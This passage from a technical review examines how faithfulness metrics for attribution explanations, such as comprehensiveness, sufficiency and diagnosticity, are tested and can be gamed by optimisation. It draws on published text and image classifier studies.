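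For attention, switching between the two edits moved the win rate across their 55 per cent pass mark in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most changes on short texts were small, with a median gap of 1.7 percentage points. But a change of edit can also decide which attribution method wins, as it did for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI:

| Attribution | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with retrieval infill |
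|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4 per cent | 42.6 per cent |
| Gradients | 83.7 per cent | 83.4 per cent |

The effect can reverse on long texts. Attention's win rate for the same model on IMDB reviews rose from 71.3 to 91.8 per cent with infill, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review leaves very little natural text. Neither deletion nor infill is clearly right, since inserted words can add evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that results depend on the edit and recommends comparing methods under the same one. This makes the comparison fair, but a different edit might still change which method wins.

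Another step is choosing which output to measure. Lan and colleagues computed SRG for Llama 3.1-8B from both ROUGE-L and perplexity, which is lower when the model is more confident in a text. On both measures, AttnLRP beat Attention Rollout, which beat AtMan. Changing the measure therefore didn't change the ranking of these three methods, although changing the order of deletion had reversed Rollout and AtMan. SRG gives Rollout the higher score, but the two curves used to compute it still rank Rollout and AtMan in opposite orders.

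The choice of output measure can still favour one attribution method over others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often deletion changes the predicted class. It notes that using the fall in probability instead would favour Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of zeroing each feature.

### The same repairs on the OR and AND models

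Filling the gaps left by deletion more naturally or training on masked inputs can't resolve the conflicts on the OR and AND models, because deletion doesn't give those models strange inputs. SRG and random partial removal change the result because they change what the researcher measures.

When averaged over the full range of rationale lengths, SRG equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On both models, the ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ has a higher SRG (0.20) than $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ (0.10). But on the OR model, the second ranking has better sufficiency (0.325 against 0.400), so it suits someone looking for a few features that are enough for the prediction.

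For partial removal, suppose the researcher removes one random feature from a two-feature rationale to measure comprehensiveness, and one random feature from outside it to measure sufficiency:

| Model | Rationale | Full comprehensiveness | Full sufficiency | Partial comprehensiveness | Partial sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
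| AND | $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The conflict disappears on both models. On the AND model, both partial scores rank $\{x_1, x_2\}$ above $\{x_1, x_3\}$, although full comprehensiveness ranked $\{x_1, x_3\}$ higher. On the OR model, every rationale scores zero because another feature can always substitute for a single missing one.

When only one feature is missing at a time, the two scores must agree on rationales of equal length. Each feature then has a fixed effect, and the effects inside and outside the rationale add up to the same total for every rationale, so a larger average effect inside means a smaller one outside. The scores agree because the test no longer measures how features work together. F-Fidelity usually removes more than one feature, so it can still detect some joint effects, but part of its improved agreement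 may have the same cause.

Some of the disagreement that remains after ROAD may be the same kind that occurs with the OR and AND models. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because one attribution method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Their correlation of about 0.6 doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from such differences and how much comes from faults in how the deleted pixels are filled in. Measuring the interaction between each rationale and the rest of the image would help separate the two.

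## Tests in which the better explanation is known or assumed

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang use two metrics to rank four explanations of one prediction and get nearly opposite orders. The model, a convolutional network (CNN), is a fairly simple text classifier, and the text is a film-review sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One metric is sufficiency. The other is a decision-flip metric, the share of tokens a researcher has to delete, most important first, before the predicted class changes. Lower is better on both.

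| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word Omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradients | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

Word Omission scores each token by how far the probability falls when only that token is removed. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. We would need to know how faithful each explanation is to decide which metric evaluates LIME correctly, and nobody knows this for a neural network. Chan and colleagues therefore test the metrics on easier pairs, where one explanation is almost certainly better.

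### Diagnosticity

Write $u \succ v$ if explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. The diagnosticity of the metric is the probability that it picks the better explanation:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and a metric that gives out random scores has 0.5, provided that the scores never tie.

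Since nobody can be certain that $u$ is better, Chan and colleagues allow a probability $\varepsilon$ that the pair is the wrong way round. They prove that this changes the measured diagnosticity by at most $\varepsilon$. When the pair is the right way round, the metric picks $u$ with probability $D$. When it is the wrong way round, the metric picks $u$ with some other probability $q$. The measured value is therefore:

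$$(1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon q = D + \varepsilon(q - D)$$

The difference $q - D$ lies between −1 and 1, so the error can't exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, a metric with a diagnosticity of 0.80 might pick $u$ in only 20 per cent of the reversed pairs. If 5 per cent of the pairs are reversed, it will score 0.77.

To make a pair, Chan and colleagues:

1. draw a random text from the test set;
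2. explain the prediction with a randomly chosen attribution method, and count the result as the more faithful explanation;
3. give every token a random score between 0 and 1, and count that as the less faithful one.

They chose from six attribution methods: LIME, Word Omission, and two versions each of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset (SST, IMDB or AG) and classifier (BERT or the CNN). The table gives each metric's average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

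| Metric | How it works | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Mean fall over ERASER's five lengths | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Mean fall over ERASER's five lengths | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Adds tokens to an empty text, least important first, and correlates each token's score with the probability after adding it | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | Deletes each token on its own and correlates its score with the resulting fall | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
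| Decision flip, share of tokens | Deletes tokens until the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Decision flip, single token | Checks whether deleting the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages for both classifiers and need only five runs. Monotonicity and correlation need one run per token, or 193 for an average IMDB review. They also say that the two decision-flip metrics rank last for both classifiers. This is true for the CNN, but for BERT the correlation metric has a lower average than one of them, the share-of-tokens metric.

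Each average comes from 24,000 pairs, so its margin of error is about half a percentage point. On the CNN, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and monotonicity are within 0.7 points of one another, and differences that small could easily be chance. On BERT, comprehensiveness has a clear lead of three points, while sufficiency and monotonicity are practically tied.

### What beating random scores proves

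Distinguishing real attributions from random ones is a weak test of a metric. With the CNN and film-review sentences from the opening example, sufficiency ranked the real attribution above the random one in 71.5 per cent of pairs, and the share-of-tokens metric did so in 63.8 per cent. Both did better than chance, but these results don't show which metric is right about LIME and Word Omission. Researchers mostly want to compare attribution methods with each other, and a metric could reliably reject random scores while getting those comparisons wrong. A better test would use an attribution that looks sensible but ignores the model, such as one that gives high scores to any word in a list of emotional words. Tomsett and colleagues used an edge detector for this purpose with images.

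Nobody measured $\varepsilon$ either. Chan and colleagues presume it is small because real attribution methods use information from the model and random scores don't. But a perfect metric would score $1-\varepsilon$, so comprehensiveness could have scored 76.7 per cent on BERT because it chose wrongly in about 23 per cent of the pairs, or because it always chose correctly and the real attribution was worse than the random one in those pairs. Both probably contributed. If such reversed pairs affected every metric equally, the ranking of the metrics would stay the same. If they can affect metrics differently, the error bound guarantees comprehensiveness's three-point lead only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.5 per cent.

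#### Ties

The test credits a metric only when it scores the real attribution strictly better than the random one, so ties count as failures. The single-token flip metric scores 8.1 per cent because deleting one token rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get a zero. If a tie earned half a point, the metric would score at most 54.0 per cent on BERT and 55.2 on the CNN. It would still come last, but its score would reflect that it can hardly tell the two explanations apart, rather than suggest that it prefers the random one nine times in ten.

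The tie rule could matter more for the share-of-tokens metric, which gives both explanations the worst possible score when no amount of deletion changes the class. If 20 per cent of the BERT pairs were ties, counting each tie as half a point would raise the metric's diagnosticity from 67.6 to 77.6 per cent, just above that of comprehensiveness, which seldom ties. Chan and colleagues don't report the number of ties, so the share-of-tokens metric's low ranking is uncertain.

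#### Attributions that are themselves deletion scores

Word Omission scores tokens by deleting them, which gives it an advantage on metrics that also delete tokens. The advantage is clearest on the correlation metric, which, according to the printed formulas, deletes each token separately and correlates the falls in probability with the attribution scores. Word Omission's scores are those same falls, so it gets a perfect correlation regardless of the model's behaviour. About a sixth of the pairs use Word Omission. Without them, the correlation metric's diagnosticity would drop from 66.9 to about 60 per cent on BERT, and from 71.0 to about 65 per cent on the CNN.

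Comprehensiveness gets a smaller benefit. Word Omission's top token is by definition the one whose removal causes the largest fall. In a 20-token sentence, ERASER's two smallest bins each delete one token if the researcher rounds up, so Word Omission gets the best possible result at two of the five lengths. LIME also runs the model on altered texts, so about a third of the pairs use an attribution method that resembles the test.

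This can't account for all of comprehensiveness's success. Even if it was right on every LIME and Word Omission pair, it must still have been right on 65 per cent of the gradient pairs to reach 76.7 per cent overall. Separate results for each attribution method would show how large the advantage is.

### Weakening words instead of deleting them

Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to test soft erasure, the change to the metrics that *Noiser* later adopted. With ordinary comprehensiveness, if two attributions pick the same two tokens but disagree about which matters more, they get the same score at a length of two. (Averaging over lengths separates them only if one of the lengths is a single token.)

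Soft erasure instead weakens every token in proportion to its score. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$. For a token with attribution score $a_i$, the procedure sets a random part of these numbers to zero:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{e}_i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Soft sufficiency sets $q = a_i$, so more important tokens keep more of their numbers, while soft comprehensiveness sets $q = 1 - a_i$, so they lose more. In the film review used earlier, "innovative" scored 0.50 and "truly" 0.12, so soft comprehensiveness would remove about half of the numbers for "innovative" and an eighth of those for "truly". Because the scores determine how much to remove from each token, the researcher doesn't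 have to choose a rationale length.

Zhao and Aletras compared real attributions with random ones on four datasets, using five attribution methods that don't delete words. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and DeepLift compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each metric gave the real attribution the better score. The ordinary versions of the metrics are Carton and colleagues' normalised scores, averaged over ERASER's five lengths.

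| Metric | Attention | Scaled attention | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 40.4 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 52.5 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| Sufficiency | 40.0 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 29.4 | 34.9 |
| Soft sufficiency | 47.9 | 48.0 | 44.4 | 46.7 | 44.1 | 46.2 |

The soft versions score higher for every attribution method. But soft comprehensiveness is right only slightly more than 50 per cent of the time, and soft sufficiency less than 50 per cent, which are modest results for a test against random numbers.

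The improvement may also be partly due to the ties that clipping produces. Soft erasure alters every token with a score above zero, so it may produce fewer ties. If a quarter of the pairs tied under ordinary comprehensiveness, counting each tie as half a point would raise its average from 39.4 to 51.9 per cent, almost the same as the soft version's. Ties might also explain why ordinary comprehensiveness did so much worse here than in Chan and colleagues' test, although the datasets, models and attribution methods differ too.

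The scale of the random baseline's scores affects soft erasure but not top-k deletion. Random scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so soft comprehensiveness would remove half of the numbers representing the text. Attention weights that add up to one over a 363-token abstract average less than 0.003 and would remove almost nothing. The random explanation would cause the larger fall in predicted probability nearly every time, however badly it ordered the tokens. A fair comparison has to put both sets of scores on the same scale first.

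Zhao and Aletras also read the table as a ranking of the attribution methods, and are surprised that DeepLift is the most faithful by soft comprehensiveness but among the least faithful by ordinary comprehensiveness. This reading conflicts with the purpose of the test. Diagnosticity assumes that DeepLift is better than random scores, so a result of 37.2 per cent is evidence against the metric. Treating the same result as evidence against DeepLift would mean giving up that assumption.

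### Harmless noise and disruptive changes

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, do not assume that any explanation is better than another. They argue that without a correct explanation for comparison, researchers can't check whether a metric measures the right thing, but can still check whether it behaves consistently. Under their framework, MetaQuantus, harmless noise should not change a metric's results, but disruptive changes should.

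The researcher adds noise to an image, or multiplies the network's weights by random numbers, then computes and scores new heatmaps. Noise counts as harmless if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the results, and their mean is the metric's overall score.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two of which measure faithfulness. Pixel flipping is a deletion score. Faithfulness correlation, which appeared in Shanklin and colleagues' list of metrics, replaces random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total attribution with the fall in output. These are the ImageNet results:

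| | Pixel flipping, image noise | Pixel flipping, weight noise | Faithfulness correlation, image noise | Faithfulness correlation, weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless noise: average p-value for a change in scores | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.497 |
| Harmless noise: share of ranks that stay the same | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| Disruption: one minus the average p-value | 0.691 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.586 |
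| Disruption: share of scores that get worse | 0.574 | 0.863 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
| Mean | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.470 | 0.490 |

Pixel flipping averages 0.698 over the two kinds of noise, narrowly the highest of the ten metrics, and faithfulness correlation averages 0.480, the lowest.

The second row is the most informative. The test ranked three attribution methods on each image, so a random reshuffle would leave a method in the same place one time in three. With noise too weak to change the prediction, faithfulness correlation kept ranks no more often than that. This may be partly because it draws random groups of pixels, so its rankings might change even without noise. Pixel flipping kept about 70 per cent of the ranks.

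The first row is much less informative. When noise causes no systematic change in a metric's scores, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Both metrics average very close to 0.5, which is about the best a metric can do unless its scores hardly change at all. An overall score of 1 is therefore not a realistic target.

The disruption test has a more serious problem. A metric passes only if its scores get worse when the network's weights change drastically, even though the researcher computes new explanations for the changed network. But an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a bad model. If we multiply the weights of Edin and colleagues' linear model $f_1$ by random numbers, we get another linear model whose new weights are again exactly the right attribution, so a metric that measured only faithfulness would not give that attribution a worse score.

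A deletion score may pass the test for a reason unrelated to the quality of the heatmap. If disruption lowers the probability of the original class from 0.90 to 0.10, deleting pixels can then lower it by at most 0.10, so the fall will be small however good the heatmap is. Pixel flipping's 0.863 may partly reflect this limit.

Like Fresz and colleagues, Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. For example, harmless noise never changed how one of the other metrics in MetaQuantus ranked the three methods. But that metric measures only how evenly a heatmap spreads its scores, which gives no information about what the network relied on.

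### Changing what a model knows

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by changing the model. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do this for explanations that a language model writes in sentences. They make two copies of a model, one with the false fact that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and one with the false fact that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is a faithful explanation, and the same sentence with "lawyer" is unfaithful. A good metric should score the "researcher" sentence higher for that copy.

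Both explanations are fluent and support the same answer, so this is a much harder test than one that uses random scores. Zaman and Srivastava call it causal diagnosticity and apply it to four tasks (fact checking, analogy completion, object counting, and multi-step reasoning). They usually insert the false fact through the prompt and write most of the explanations from templates so that each one mentions the fact that differs.

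The best metric varied with the task and the model, but Filler Tokens was the most reliable overall. It replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Metrics with continuous scores generally did better than those with yes-or-no results, though the continuous scores could be oversensitive to noise.

In the published paper, Zaman and Srivastava give half a point for a tie. In an earlier version, they counted ties against the metric, as Chan and colleagues did. Under that rule, with one model on the fact-checking task, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.008 and the continuous version scored 0.824. Half points would have raised the first score to as much as 0.504, still well below the second. The scoring rule therefore accounted for up to three-fifths of the gap.

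Even here the right answer isn't guaranteed, because the edit may fail. The earlier version checked this by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to the two explanations. The supposedly faithful one was more probable in nearly all fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the false facts about capital cities conflicted with what the models had already learned. Diagnosticity on the analogy task is hard to interpret if many of the labels are wrong.

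None of this directly tests comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which score words in the input. Like comprehensiveness, Filler Tokens removes something and measures the resulting drop, but it removes the model's own reasoning and leaves the question intact, so its success is weak evidence for deletion scores. The design is easier to apply to deletion scores than the results are, because a researcher could also train two classifiers to rely on different words in the same text and swap their attributions.

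### Planting a shortcut

One way to know which explanation is better is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Suppose a researcher adds the made-up word "zib" to many training reviews and labels all of them positive. If adding "zib" to a negative review then turns the trained classifier's prediction positive, the classifier has evidently learned to use the word. On such a review, an attribution that ranks "zib" first is better than one that ranks it last, and the researcher can count how often a metric rates the better one as more faithful.

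The check on the classifier is essential because, as Hedström and colleagues point out, a model trained on a dataset built to have known important features may still rely on others.

A single planted word makes an easy test, because deleting it removes the prediction and keeping it alone preserves the prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should both pass. With two planted words, the result depends on how they work together. Suppose a review contains "zib" and "vop", and the classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive when the shortcut is active and 0.10 when it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) Compare a rationale that names both planted words with one that names "zib" and the ordinary word "dull":

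| Shortcut | Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | zib, vop | 0.85 | 0 |
| Either word is enough | zib, dull | 0 | 0 |
| Both words are necessary | zib, vop | 0.85 | 0 |
| Both words are necessary | zib, dull | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only comprehensiveness ranks the first rationale higher when either word is enough, and only sufficiency does when both are necessary. If ties count against the metric, comprehensiveness would have a diagnosticity of 1 on the first kind of shortcut and 0 on the second, and sufficiency would have the reverse. Which metric scores better therefore depends on the shortcut the researcher chooses.

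Knowing the whole model doesn't remove this difficulty. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on transparent models such as linear regression, where the correct attribution is known. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't conflict on a linear model if both use the same edits, so such a test can reveal a broken metric but can't show which of these two is better. The OR and AND models are just as transparent, and the two metrics still conflict on them.

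The same dispute has come up over written explanations. In one test, a hint is planted in the prompt, and the model's reasoning counts as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Many of the explanations that failed this test were faithful according to other metrics, including more than half of them for some models. A short rationale also has to leave things out, so a missing shortcut word doesn't always prove that the rest of the rationale is wrong.

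### Whether the tests pick the same metric

The winners of these tests are hard to compare because the tests cover different metrics:

| Test | Metrics compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, real against random attributions | Six deletion-based metrics for text | Comprehensiveness |
| Zhao and Aletras, real against random attributions | Ordinary and soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
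| Hedström and colleagues, noise and disruption | Two faithfulness metrics for images, and eight others | Pixel flipping |
| Zaman and Srivastava, edited models | Metrics for written explanations | Filler Tokens |

The results agree that metrics that correlate attribution scores with the effects of separate deletions are relatively weak. These metrics had lower averages than comprehensiveness and sufficiency in Chan and colleagues' test (even with the help of Word Omission), and a lower average than pixel flipping in MetaQuantus. Deleting features cumulatively isn't enough to do better, since the share-of-tokens flip metric also does this and did worse than the correlation metric on the CNN. Tomsett and colleagues' single-pixel correlation was also less reliable than their deletion curves. These tests applied three different standards and covered both text and images, so they are fairly good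 evidence against the correlation metrics, at least for comparing explanations of individual inputs.

Comprehensiveness also beat sufficiency in both studies that tested them, but its lead on the CNN was negligible, and both studies assume that real attributions are better than random ones. Both also used ERASER's bins, which delete at most half of the text for comprehensiveness and at least half for sufficiency. According to Chan and colleagues, comprehensiveness led on BERT because the network processes each word in the context of all the others, so removing important words disturbs the whole text. But sufficiency removes even more of the context, and its scores depend on the model's response to the few words left. It may have done worse because of how much text was deleted rather than what it measures. Repeating the test with the same amounts deleted for both metrics would separate the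 two explanations and would need no new attributions or models.

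## Tests in which explanations are optimised for the metric

If a higher score means a better explanation, a researcher could skip the attribution methods and search for the ranking with the highest score. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable when such a search is possible. An explanation $e^*$ solves metric $m$ on input $x$ if $m(x,e^*) \ge m(x,e)$ for every explanation $e$. This search is possible for comprehensiveness and sufficiency because computing them takes only the input, the ranking and the model, and whoever produces the explanation has all three. A model can't search for its highest-scoring predictions in the same way, because it doesn't have the correct labels.

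### Searching for the best ranking

Zhou and Shah averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every rationale length and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, which they call Δ, is the same quantity as SRG, the insertion area minus the deletion area. Hase and colleagues had already searched for explanations that score well on each metric separately. Zhou and Shah used beam search to look for one ranking that scores well on both, and Edin and colleagues later adopted this search to find AOPC limits.

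They tested a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The last column of the table comes from retrained classifiers, described below.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference Δ | Words deleted before the class changes | Precision on planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.79 |
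| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Word Omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.72 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.20 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME, with a Δ of 0.697. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME, and they recommend the search to practitioners.

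They also suggest that one ranking could be optimal for both scores, because the search came first on both. But this shows only that the search beat the other methods, which may all fall short of the best attainable scores. On the OR model, no ranking is optimal for both.

### Checks for overfitting

A ranking could score well on Δ by exploiting unusual classifier outputs on a few edited texts. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. The search's rankings needed the fewest deletions to change the class, although the search had not optimised that score. The search did worse than LIME at predicting the effect of deleting single words (a correlation of 0.438 against 0.527). When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, the search's scores fell slightly faster than the others but remained the highest. This is decent evidence that its scores didn't depend on a few such texts.

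Zhou and Shah also found monotonicity faulty because it gave random rankings the best average score, even though it did well in Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity test. They attribute this to words that count against the prediction. A good ranking puts these words last, and monotonicity adds words starting from the lowest-ranked, so the probability falls before it rises.

The planted evidence gives the most independent check. Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels, then inserted or replaced words to indicate each label, so that a new classifier had to use those words. Precision is the share of planted words that a ranking puts at the top. The search and LIME tie at 0.79 in the table, which averages precision over six kinds of planting. The search did better than LIME when a planted sentence marked only one class (0.92 against 0.84), but worse when planted sentences marked both (0.67 against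 0.72). Its higher Δ therefore made it neither better nor worse overall at finding the planted words.

### What a score means after a search

LIME's high score is informative because LIME does not optimise the score and could have done badly. A search that maximises the score is bound to do well, so its result mainly shows that the search works. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains attributions against a deletion-type objective. It reports a good result on a photograph of a dog and a cat, but presents this only as confirmation that the algorithm works on that type of network.

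Optimisation can also make a measure misleading, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case in which the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The harm is slight if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise. In an invented example, a text has 1,000 candidate rankings, and nearly all of them score within 0.05 of their true quality. One poor ranking, with a true quality of 0.10, scores 0.90 because its edited texts happen to confuse the classifier. A researcher comparing five attribution methods would almost never come across that ranking, but a search for the highest score would choose it.

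Zhou and Shah themselves give another reason not to count an optimal score as a merit. A researcher can take any attribution method and define a metric that measures how close an explanation is to that method's output, which makes the method optimal by definition. They propose judging explanations by whether they help people with useful tasks, such as finding a false clue that a model has learned.

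### Raising the score by changing the model

A researcher can also leave the explanations alone and change the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploit the fact that rationales and texts with holes in them look different from complete texts. They trained a second classifier to tell these apart and to identify the class that the original model had predicted. They then wrapped the original model in a program that:

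1. returns the original output for a complete text;
2. returns a probability of 1 for the predicted class if the text is a rationale on its own;
3. returns a probability of 0 for that class if the text is missing its rationale.

If the original probability is $c$, a perfect detector raises comprehensiveness to $c$ and lowers sufficiency to $c-1$, the best possible values. The rationales were the top 10 per cent of tokens. These are some of the comprehensiveness scores:

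| Dataset and attribution | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| MultiRC, random | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The average gain was 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. (The published results for random rankings are identical on these two datasets, so one set is probably a copying error.) The models' F1 on complete texts didn't change on either dataset. It fell by at most 1.5 points on the others, where the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for an edited one.

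Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. On film reviews, nearly all the gain came from the random rankings, and the three real attribution methods improved by less than 0.01 on average. Their rationales already kept most of the original probability, so they had little room to improve.

The scores correctly describe how the wrapped model responds to edited texts. But the rule that produces this response never operates on a complete review, so it plays no part in how the model classifies one. Two models can make the same predictions, with the same explanations, and score 0.18 and 0.89. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Normalising by attainable limits wouldn't detect the rule, because the wrapped model's rationale reaches the upper limit at the tested length.

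The result is weaker evidence against comparing attribution methods on one ordinary model. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method, so they tested each method on a different wrapped model.

Training on masked texts doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of gaming. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the model's prediction. It gives the rationale to a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts and checks whether the evaluator can recover the label. Hsia and colleagues listed the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, using no other information about the model. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, close enough to the model's 92.5 to pass. With 100 words, it reached 92.4.

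### Training a network to produce high-scoring heatmaps

Images have far too many pixels for a beam search over each one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead train a second network to produce heatmaps that score well, a method they call Ra-NEM. For each training image, the procedure is to:

1. score every pixel, using the classifier's internal representation of the image;
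2. add random noise to the scores and keep the top $k$ pixels, for six random values of $k$;
3. replace the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise;
4. adjust the heatmap network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

Each pixel is either kept or dropped, so step 4 uses a smooth approximation of that choice to calculate the adjustments. The classifier never changes. Training takes 10 to 20 minutes, after which each heatmap takes a few milliseconds to produce.

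This training rewards keeping the right pixels, which insertion measures. The usual deletion score removes the most important pixels first, and the OR model shows that a ranking can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. Møller and colleagues argue that optimising either score optimises the other, because the deletion area is one minus the insertion area if both use the same replacement. But their formula for deletion removes the least important pixels first.

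They scored the heatmaps by insertion area minus deletion area, the same difference that Zhou and Shah optimised, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier heatmap network) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Although Ra-NEM was trained for the score and had the highest average, 0.494, it came only fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it ranked lower there because it predicts each heatmap in a single pass, without refining it by running the classifier on edited copies of the image.

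The gains carried over to a related metric, the share of pixels that must be replaced before the predicted class changes. Ra-NEM needed 16.8 per cent on ResNet50 and 21.2 per cent on ConvNeXt, compared with 24.2 and 43.8 per cent for RISE. This result is more impressive if the training rewarded only insertion, but the test still uses images with pixels set to zero, and Ra-NEM was trained on such images.

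Two further tests don't delete anything. Ra-NEM's heatmaps were the most stable on average when noise was added to the image, but a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable. The heatmaps changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so they don't simply outline the main object. Neither result shows that the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels.

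Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) had trained a similar network a few months earlier in *Learn to Rank*, with both deletion and insertion in its objective. They ranked regions instead of single pixels because they expected pixel-level training to exploit weaknesses of the classifier. With three refinement steps per image, their heatmaps had the best deletion and insertion scores of ten methods on a vision transformer.

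They also multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the average fall in the classifier's output. The output fell by 12.5 per cent with their method, slightly worse than the 11.2 per cent with TIS, which removes groups of image patches. It fell by 48.7 per cent with MDA, which optimises deletion and insertion separately for each image, and this was the second worst result. But the test depends on the size of the heatmap's scores as well as their order, and a heatmap of all ones would leave the image unchanged and so cause no fall. MDA's poor result may therefore reflect low scores across the image rather than a bad ranking.

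### Optimising insertion alone

Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested an unrestrained search in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. For each image, they adjusted a series of nested masks to maximise the classifier's output at five levels of insertion. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, the search scored 0.849 on insertion, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.207, the worst of all the methods. The same happened on VGG16, but not on a vision transformer, where the search's deletion score of 0.184 was better than another method's 0.243.

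A failure to transfer can mean that two metrics have different targets, as on the OR model, or that the optimised explanation exploits a fault in one of them. Further tests point to a fault:

- When they ran the optimisation on entirely black images, it made the classifiers predict the requested class at least 92.8 per cent of the time. The evidence must have come from the pattern of the masks.
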